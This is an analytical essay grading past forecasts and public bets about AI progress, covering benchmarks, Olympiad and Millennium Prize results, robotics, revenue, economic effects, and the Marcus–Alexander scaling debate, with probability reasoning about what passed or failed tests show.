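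The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, went out of date even faster. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the results came out. Todd puts the top score at 53% by the end of 2025, whereas he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

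These percentages come from very few problems. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set had 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The experts' 14% forecast for the end of 2026 meant about two. Earlier models had solved only one each, but not always the same one, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but three lucky solutions can move the score by 20 points.

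One large group did much better. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024 for scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
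| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for 2025. These participants were unusual, though. They came mainly through the social media posts and newsletter of a group that follows AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some also had an advantage on FrontierMath because they made their forecasts after OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24%, which happened while the survey was open. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, had entered her forecasts a week before OpenAI announced that result. In her own review, she found that she had been too low on FrontierMath and too high on nearly every other benchmark.

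Todd traces his early errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misinterpreted benchmark scores. They typically follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first as a gain of only two points will expect the next gain to be small too.

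### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

The largest error in Todd's comparison concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054. The survey is part of the series for which Katja Grace collected tasks in 2016, and she has run it four times, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

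On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, using a model that isn't available to the public. According to Metz's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, the agents took 88 hours, and OpenAI's researchers helped by carrying ideas between groups of agents.

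Later forecasts were less far off, but still low:

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | Median date about 2054 |
| August–September 2025 | 277 experts on the Institute's panel | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 2025 | Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| Summer 2026 | Top forecasters | 5% during 2026 |

The last row comes from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields keep failing on it. An event with a 5% chance happens one time in 20, so this miss alone proves little, but it is more worrying as one of a series of misses in the same direction.

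The panel's question was also easier to satisfy than the researchers' because it counted "substantially assist" as well as "solve". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the panellists' reasons. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. The solution came about 20 months later, from a different company. Panellists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

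If solutions arrive at random at that historical rate, once every 25 years on average, the chance of another one is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' median forecasts were 10% and 20%. Whatever their reasoning, these forecasts are about what they would be if AI had made no difference to how fast people solve such problems.

Some forecasts may have been low because of the prize rules rather than the mathematics. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several panellists thought this made a "yes" by 2027 nearly impossible. Someone who read the question that way could have expected a proof in 2026 and still forecast close to zero.

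Sceptical commentators also failed to predict the progress in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who did predict it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In spring 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by 1 January 2026. One person accepted, with $500 on each side. Another accepted a version that runs until 2030, staking $1,500 against $500.

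Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the first deadline. In a comment under the offer, Barnett went through the milestones and explained what he had got wrong:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU | The trend already pointed to more than 90% within a few years, and guessing alone scores 25% |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | Computing used in training was doubling every six months, which would be enough if it continued |
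| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | A wrong program could pass the benchmark's checks |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | He had relied on someone who may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away | He still thought they were right |
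| A Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the standard was lower than he had intended |

Most of these mistakes have little to do with deep questions about intelligence. Barnett hadn't extended the published trends, and he hadn't read the MATH problems until a new model did unexpectedly well on them. The previous record on MATH, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. That low score made the benchmark look harder than it was for the larger models of the time.

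Barnett didn't expect AI to transform the world soon. He wrote that his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically changing human life. He had always thought there was a wide gap between the two, and had chosen benchmarks partly because people on both sides expected AI to master them before AGI. This made it easy for the two sides to agree on the milestones, but the milestones were a poor measure of the danger they had first argued about.

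Several readers also objected that the small number of takers wasn't evidence that people with short timelines were insincere. Anyone who took the 2030 version needed at least a 75% chance of winning to break even, so someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could reasonably refuse it. And anyone who expected a catastrophe had little use for money that would arrive afterwards.

### Olympiad gold by 2025

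Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, disagreed about how AI would advance. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps, while Christiano expected smoother progress. They looked for a question on which their views would lead to different forecasts, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

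In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a hit for Yudkowsky. He made a better forecast than Christiano, but if his probability was close to 16%, he also thought AI would probably fail. With Yudkowsky at 16% and Christiano at 8%, the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's forecasts. That is modest evidence about who understands AI better, and weaker evidence for sudden jumps, since a fast but smooth trend could also have produced a gold medal by 2025.

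Both men came closer than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave the same outcome 2.3%.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Sceptics have done best on robots. In 2018, Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of predictions with specific dates and promised to grade them every year for 32 years. The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* reports on his eighth scorecard, from 1 January 2026. Brooks thought his predictions had held up well and had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

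For example, he had predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He now saw no sign of a general solution. He had also predicted that before 2048 no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and he still thought building one was much harder than most people imagine.

Many of these predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so only an early arrival can refute them. If a care robot arrives in 2060, "no earlier than 2028" will still count as correct, although it was 32 years too early. A cautious forecaster can therefore build a perfect record by choosing dates that are much too soon. Brooks does note when a date now looks too early, as he did for a colony on Mars. A probability for each of several years would have been more informative.

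Brooks also grades his own predictions, and one of his verdicts depends on how "self-driving" is defined. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, and a passenger might reasonably call them self-driving. Brooks uses an older definition, in which the car also needs no help from a remote person. When a power cut in December 2025 turned off San Francisco's traffic lights, many Waymo cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what to do. Waymo replies that its staff only choose between options and that the car always does the driving. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is mostly about the definition.

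### Musk's forecast and Marcus's list

In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quoted the full statement and challenged Musk to bet. Marcus had offered $1 million of his own money. The investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, but Musk didn't reply.

Marcus followed up with 14 tasks that he seriously doubted AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. Nobody ran a formal test of the whole list, so the verdicts here are approximate:

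| Task | Done by the end of 2025? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drive reliably in a new place, even in odd circumstances, without human help | No | Waymo's cars still needed staff to help them |
| Drive off-road without maps, across streams and around fallen trees | Probably not | Nobody appears to have shown all of this |
| Learn to ride a mountain bike on forest trails | Probably not | Nobody appears to have shown it |
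| Clean unfamiliar homes | No | Brooks found that robots lacked human dexterity |
| Make coffee or breakfast in a random kitchen | No | The same problem |
| Babysit in an unfamiliar home | No | Brooks considered walking humanoid robots unsafe to be near |
| Care for an elderly or infirm person | No | Brooks saw no general solution |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | In January 2026, Cotra was fairly sure that AI couldn't match a ten-year-old at *Pokémon* |
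| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it | Unclear | Nobody appears to have run the test |
| Write biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts | Probably, on some attempts | The task doesn't specify how often AI must succeed |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably, on some attempts | The same gap in the wording |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | No known example |
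| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | No known example |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | No | No known example without heavy human involvement |

On this count, Marcus was right about 11 of the 14 tasks and possibly wrong about three. He had also allowed for a few wrong predictions. To refute Musk, he needed only one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI couldn't, and the books and screenplays were enough.

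The list is weaker evidence about language models because half of its tasks, seven in all, require a body. AI improved enormously at reading, writing and mathematics in 2024 and 2025, but those gains would not necessarily change the result for these tasks.

Musk has since moved his date. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. He originally predicted a wait of about 20 months. If the new deadline turns out to be right, the wait will have been about 44 months. The 2027 forecast is still open and has the same defect as the first, because Musk hasn't specified a test for "smarter".

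### Revenue, work and the economy

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecast, so the records so far don't support a simple rule that AI beats forecasts on tests and falls short of them in the real world. The 421 participants in Epoch AI's analysis expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra's forecast was similarly low, at about $17 billion.

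Forecasts were too low again the following year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. His own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may prove too high.

Forecasts of AI use at work are harder to score. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%, which looks like another underestimate. However, the Institute had told its panel that the figure for late 2024 was 2%, and Murphy and colleagues note that the researchers behind that estimate later revised it to a range whose midpoint is 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, the forecasters underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, which was about 40% in a year rather than the doubling they expected.

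Other forecasts about society were accurate or too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Participants in Epoch AI's analysis expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

A company can sell a better model to millions of existing customers within days, while a robotaxi operator has to buy cars and get permission in one city after another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster compares capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected driverless cars to have less than 7% of the American ride-hailing market by 2027, though he thought they would eventually take nearly all of it. The median expert on the panel expected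 20% by 2030. Neither deadline has arrived, so these forecasts can't yet show whether forecasters also underestimate deployment.

### Why the loudest claims do worse than surveys

AI Forecast Ledger collects and grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had graded five of its 11 predictions, and only the one about Olympiad gold was correct. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would soon outperform radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk's. Taken alone, this record would suggest that people exaggerate AI progress, which is the opposite of what the panels' results suggest.

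The same set of opinions can produce both impressions. Suppose 100 people each predict the year AI will reach some milestone, and their answers are spread evenly between 2026 and 2065. If AI reaches it in 2030, ten people predicted too early a year and nearly 90 too late a year, and the median answer is about 15 years too late. But the ten earliest forecasts are the most startling, so they get the most attention, and someone who tracked only those ten would find that all of them were too early.

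Deadlines add to this effect. A forecast about next year can be scored next year, while Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away remains unresolved. The forecasts scored in a record's first years are therefore mostly short-range, and most people who make dramatic short-range forecasts are enthusiasts.

The two methods also measure error differently. The ledger scores a forecast by whether it came true by its date, so one that comes true three months late is as wrong as one that never does. Todd considers how late it was. He suggests that anyone who had stretched the company leaders' "six months" to between six and 18 months would have done well. He judges *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, in a similar way, citing an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Many of its dates would count as misses on a strict reading, but a delay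 of a few months is a much smaller error than the 28 years in the researchers' survey.

A grader's choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of forecasts. In 2016, Hinton claimed that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger grades this claim by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and counts it as a miss because their number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't settle whether a program could read scans better than they could, because hospitals may keep hiring radiologists for legal reasons or for their other work.

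Five verdicts are also a very small sample. A group whose claims come true half the time would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time.

The panels also have a selection problem. People write benchmark questions about tests on which AI still scores badly and developers are trying to raise the scores, so results usually have much more room to land above a forecast than below it. Todd's examples also lean towards mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced fastest, and include no household robots.

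A fairer record would fix the forecasters and the questions before anyone knows the results, and would keep every answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes close to this for its own members. It has also begun to repeat old questions, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes, so readers will be able to see how much people change their forecasts after being wrong. Musk, Marcus and Brooks are answering different questions, so nobody can yet compare their accuracy directly.

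## What a passed or failed question shows

Suppose a sceptic gives a milestone a 5% chance of being reached by a certain date, and an enthusiast gives it 60%. Success is 12 times as likely on the enthusiast's view as on the sceptic's (0.60 / 0.05), so it favours the enthusiast by 12 to 1. Failure favours the sceptic by only 2.4 to 1 (0.95 / 0.40). Someone who found the two views equally credible beforehand should be 92% confident in the enthusiast's view after a success, but only 70% confident in the sceptic's after a failure.

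A success counts more against the sceptic than a miss counts against the enthusiast, because a forecast of 5% is close to certainty that the milestone won't be reached. It would take three misses on independent milestones to cancel out one success. If the sceptic had said 30%, a success would have favoured the enthusiast by only 2 to 1.

This calculation works only if both people stated their probabilities beforehand. After a success, the sceptic may remember thinking the chances were about even, which would shrink the ratio from 12 to 1.2. After a failure, the enthusiast may remember having meant a later date.

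The forecasts also have to follow from the views being tested. Someone who thinks language models only store and recombine text could still give a model a 60% chance of passing a bar exam, because stored text might be enough. A pass would be no evidence against that person's view, even if it surprised everyone else.

### Alexander and Marcus on scaling

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of sentences that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. When the prompt described one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 gave the total as 24. When the prompt described someone who grew up in Mykonos, it gave their fluent language as Creole. Marcus concluded that training ever larger networks on text had been a fair experiment, and that its failure was a reason to consider other approaches.

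In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander gave nine of these prompts to the latest version of GPT-3, which got five to seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried similar prompts, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples to the training data. He then tried six prompts from an August 2020 article in which Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised the original GPT-3, and scored the new version at 4.5 out of 6.

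Alexander saw a cycle in this. A critic finds a simple task that a model fails and says it requires real intelligence, a bigger model does the task a year or two later, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. He expected the next few models to fix the current mistakes too. He also stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, since a slightly better version of a very crude chatbot would still be very crude.

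Alexander's test probably exaggerated the improvement. Davis pointed out that Alexander had tried only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the new one got worse at. If a model gets half of such prompts right, more or less at random, and someone reruns the same model on six of its failures, it will get about three right without having improved. When Davis reran the full set from the 2020 article, he found a much smaller gain, and some answers were worse than before.

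It is also unclear how much of the gain came from size. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given prompt correctly. But he thought the models still had no internal model of the world, so new mistakes of the same kinds would remain easy to find. He cared about whether the general weakness persisted, not whether a model could now handle "the specific strings" he and Davis had tried. This resembles Davis's argument for testing variants. Reusing an example from their earlier work, Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it answered, with step-by-step reasoning, that this would take nine months.

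Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. If Marcus and Alexander both gave them a 95% chance of success, the likelihood ratio would be 1 whatever happened, so the result would not be evidence for either man's view over the other's.

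Alexander and Marcus mainly disagreed about what the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 implied. GPT-2 had about 1 billion adjustable numbers and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander estimated roughly 100 trillion for the brain, a figure he called irresponsible. He argued that if a system far smaller than a brain reasons badly and one 100 times larger reasons better, this can hardly show that a still larger one will fail. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and she scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but her mistakes suggest that a wrong answer doesn't prove that whoever gave it lacks a world model.

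Alexander then made five predictions with probabilities, and Marcus accepted two of them as bets in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* Both bets concern what the first AGI will be like. In this debate, a symbolic system is one that applies explicit rules to explicit facts, as a database or a proof checker does.

| Prediction about the first AGI | Alexander | Marcus | If true, favours Alexander by | If false, favours Marcus by |
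|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will need no paradigm shift after 2022 | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| It will need no deliberately added symbolic system | 66% | 20% | 3.3 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

These are much better questions than the GPT-4 bet, because the two men gave different probabilities and the predictions follow directly from their views. The men disagreed less than their tone suggested, since Alexander himself thought a paradigm shift more likely than not. But nobody can settle either prediction until people agree that AGI exists. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034.

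### What later models did

The two men's shorter-term predictions have mostly come true, because most of them were compatible:

| Prediction from June 2022 | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Alexander: new models will soon fix the particular mistakes that critics point out | Mostly right |
| Marcus: GPT-4 will still make many mistakes in physical and causal reasoning | Right; in 2023 it got only two or three of Davis's eight eclipse questions, even with tools |
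| Alexander (66%): before 2030, a model will make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning | Open, but close; the best models got 96–98% of *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try |
| Marcus: a model like GPT-3, only bigger, won't be able to answer subtle questions about whole novels and films | Untested, because developers changed the training as well as the size |

Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if the last of these failed. He was responding to Scott Aaronson, who had asked for a task that even a "GPT-10" would fail without new ideas. The commitment was clear, but testing it required a model that no company had a commercial reason to build.

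Alexander's image bet, made with a reader called Vitor rather than with Marcus, was a more direct test. Vitor had written that image generators confused the parts of a scene because they lacked a world model, and that fixing this would be as hard as solving AI as a whole. ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly in June 2025, which was strong evidence against Vitor's view.

Alexander's win counted much less against Marcus's view. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but said he had stayed out of it because developers can train a model to handle any known set of prompts. He had published this point about specific strings three years earlier, so it was not an excuse made up after the fact.

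Marcus objected to Alexander's claim that AI had come to "master image compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. It failed four times in a row. But it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Marcus had made up that prompt himself, so memorised prompts can't explain all of the improvement.

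Alexander had published a failure too. His picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key came out slightly wrong. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, while Marcus blamed limits inherent in language models. A tester could compare the two explanations by asking for a single three-headed bear and, separately, five ordinary animals in a fixed order. The five animals should be harder if memory is the problem, while the bear should be harder if the model can't reason about parts and wholes.

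### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by setting a harder test whenever AI passes the old one. Sometimes sceptics do this to avoid conceding. In other cases, the old test was a poor proxy from the start, which became clear when AI passed it.

Alexander recalls that in 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat a grandmaster could also decide that chess was boring and that it preferred to write poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but couldn't even play draughts. Its skill at chess hadn't come with those other abilities, so anyone who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had a good reason.

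A sceptic can't explain a model's pass entirely by blaming the test. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that models lack understanding and, independently, 70% sure that a certain exam requires it. If both beliefs are true, a model has a 5% chance of passing. Otherwise, it has a 60% chance. After a pass, the sceptic should be 38% sure that the exam requires understanding and 59% sure that models lack it. The belief about the exam changes more, so "it was a bad test" is a reasonable response. But a sceptic who says this and remains 80% sure that models lack understanding has ignored part of the evidence.

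The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an example of such a proxy in the same debate. He argued in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that GPT-3 extrapolates text without representing anyone's intentions, and that this was why nobody used it to answer email, write articles or draft legal briefs. People now use language models for all three. Either the models have gained some grasp of intentions, or these tasks require less of it than Pinker thought.

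Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a system with a world model would answer the cookie question correctly 95% of the time, and a system without one would do so 50% of the time by matching patterns. A failure then favours "no world model" by 10 to 1, while a pass favours "world model" by only 1.9 to 1. Marcus could therefore reasonably learn more from GPT-2's failures than from its successors' passes. But he would have to count the passes as evidence too, and ten independent passes would favour a world model by about 600 to 1.

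Marcus's main standard, that AI should understand whole films and novels, has been fairly stable. He used it in his challenge to Elon Musk, his 2022 reply to Alexander and his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage. The tasks he says AI fails at have become much harder, from counting four cookies to arranging five bizarre characters on a stage. In 2022 he wrote that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 instead of one. The harder examples are consistent with that view, but they are also a sign of how much the models have improved.

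Enthusiasts can also claim more than a result shows. Passing five prompts doesn't show mastery of composition, and Alexander made a broader claim in 2025. He wrote that every time people had said AI could never do something without real understanding, it had done it through better pattern-matching. At the time, AI still hadn't completed several of Marcus's tasks or Alexander's own drawing of the fox.

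### Do reasoning models confirm Marcus's claim?

In May 2026, Marcus (2026) complained that people misremember his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He said its claim was narrower than critics think, namely that making language models larger would not by itself lead to AGI and that developers would need to add symbolic tools.

Marcus was already making this narrow claim in June 2022, when he put the probability that AGI would need symbol manipulation at 80% and explicitly exempted hybrid systems from his criticism of language models. But he has also made a broader claim. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a February 2025 post on LessWrong, quotes his profile as saying that he had warned in 2022 "that scaling would run out". Scaling could fall short of AGI and still bring large gains for many years, so evidence for the narrow claim doesn't establish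 the broad one.

Two changes since 2022 are relevant to the narrow claim. In reasoning training, developers have a model attempt many problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They also connect models to conventional software, such as code interpreters and proof checkers.

Marcus thinks both changes support him. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the idea that scaling would be enough, and that it had failed to produce AGI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) wrote that the leading companies were moving towards hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems without admitting it. He now counts the programming assistant Claude Code as a hybrid, because it runs code and works within a framework of ordinary software.

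The LessWrong post gives the opposite reading, that reasoning models are still language models, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning". On this view, a code interpreter is a tool like a mathematician's calculator, and using a calculator doesn't show that the mathematician's brain needed a new component. The model also learned from training when to use the tool and what to type into it.

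The evidence supports Marcus more on scaling than on symbols. Reasoning training is a real addition to the methods of 2022, so the best current systems aren't just bigger versions of GPT-3. It is debatable whether this addition amounts to a paradigm shift. Even if it does, it favours Marcus over Alexander by only 1.5 to 1, because Alexander had given such a shift a 60% chance.

The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. GPT-4 had symbolic tools when Davis and Aaronson gave it their 105 problems, but it did far worse than o1-preview, which differed mainly in being trained to reason. The two models differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the training mattered more than the tools.

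Proof checkers are harder to classify. A checker that only confirms a finished proof contributes no ideas to it. But if a system uses the checker's verdicts to choose its next step, the symbolic part helps find the proof. Running the same system on new problems with and without the checker would show how much it helps.

Marcus anticipated this dispute in 2022, when he objected that Alexander's phrase "deep-learning-based" was too vague because it could cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms. He added that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system, both camps would claim it. The same objection now applies to "neurosymbolic". If any model that can run a program qualifies, almost no useful system could count as evidence against him.

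In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus concedes that his 2022 essay didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web sources, might work.

### Changing one's mind and asking for more

Bryan Caplan, by contrast, changed his mind when GPT-4 got an A on his midterm. He had expected AI to earn As and Bs about equally often by 2029. At that rate, it would have only an 11% chance of getting at least five As on six exams, so he had in effect given himself an 89% chance of winning his bet. After the result, he put his chance at 10–15%.

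Caplan also raised his estimate of the chance that the next version of DALL-E could illustrate his graphic novel, though he hadn't bet on that. This is a good sign that he had changed his view of AI and not just of one exam. But he still had doubts about AI's wider effects. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his bet against the co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which runs until the end of 2044. Caplan still expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

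Other sceptics respond to a pass by asking for a harder question. One of Caplan's readers complained that these sceptics keep pointing to a harder question B that AI gets wrong, and ignore that AI can now answer question A, which it couldn't do six months earlier. The complaint is fair when the sceptic gives AI no credit for A. A harder question is still useful if the sceptic accepts that AI passed the old one and states in advance what a pass on the new one would mean.

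Marcus did some of this after the image bet. He conceded its terms, proposed a new bet, and predicted that failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. "Easy" needs a definition, which could be based on his own experience of finding half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. Someone who tries one random prompt a minute would find about six in an hour if the model fails 10% of the time. A skilled critic who aims for weak points could find six at a much lower failure rate. The terms should therefore limit both the critic's time and the number of prompts.

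### From abilities to effects

As AI has passed more tests, sceptics have increasingly turned to its effects on the economy. In November 2026, the writer Richard Hanania distinguished the prediction that AI will get much better very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thought the first had clearly come true, which made it more puzzling that AI had not brought growth, job losses or changes to daily life.

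Predictions about what AI will be able to do are easy to confuse with predictions about its effects, because an effect usually requires an ability. Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 20% chance of acquiring some ability by 2030 and, if it does, a 30% chance of transforming an industry by then. The overall chance of a transformation is 6%. If AI acquires the ability early, that chance rises to 30%, so the sceptic should consider a transformation five times as likely as before but still expect it not to happen.

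The best objection to Hanania's puzzle is that businesses may need ten years to reorganise around a new technology. If so, both a sceptic and a patient enthusiast would expect small effects in 2026, and those effects are evidence only against people who predicted large ones by now. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than forecasters expected, so not all the effects are late.

### Freddie deBoer's offer

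The writer Freddie deBoer tried to turn this dispute into a bet. deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, demanded that people who make extreme claims about AI show him what it does now instead of predicting what it will do. In February 2026 he offered to bet Alexander that the American economy would still be normal three years later. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* quotes all 17 conditions. He would win only if every one of them held on 14 February 2029. Seven of them show how much change he was willing to call normal:

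| Measure | Condition | An outcome he could still win with |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | At most 18% | More than one worker in six unemployed |
| GDP after inflation | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | Growth of 10% a year |
| Labour productivity | Growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | Growth of 6% a year |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | Shares triple in value |
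| Jobs in professional and business services | No more than 35% below the February 2026 level | A third of these jobs gone |
| Income share of the richest 1% | Below 35% | A share of 34% |
| Jobs in each official occupational category | No category loses half or more | Every category loses 40%, if the other conditions hold |

The other ten cover inflation, profits, wages, inequality and similar measures.

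deBoer had reasons for such wide limits. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, drew a comment from him explaining that he didn't want to lose because of a catastrophe unrelated to AI. Unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for other reasons. He also thought 18% should be no obstacle for anyone who really expected AI to put vast numbers of people out of work.

The best objection is that the result might be weak evidence about AI either way. The economist Arnold Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, yet he rejected deBoer's scepticism and thought many or all of the limits would be gone within six or eight years. If deBoer was 95% confident, a win would favour his view over Kling's by only 1.6 to 1.

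A loss could be just as uninformative because of the condition on occupations. The terms don't specify whether a "category" is a broad group or a narrow one such as interpreters and translators. A narrow occupation could lose half its jobs while the rest of the economy barely changed. Excluding occupations with fewer than, say, a million workers would fix this.

Traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61% chance in February 2026. On a companion page, *Will the US economy still be normal*, they priced the conditions separately, with the one on occupations at 71% and four others between 78% and 86%. If those five were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 34%. The 61% price for the whole set suggests that traders thought any failures would come together in one upheaval, though these are play-money prices and may not be consistent with each other.

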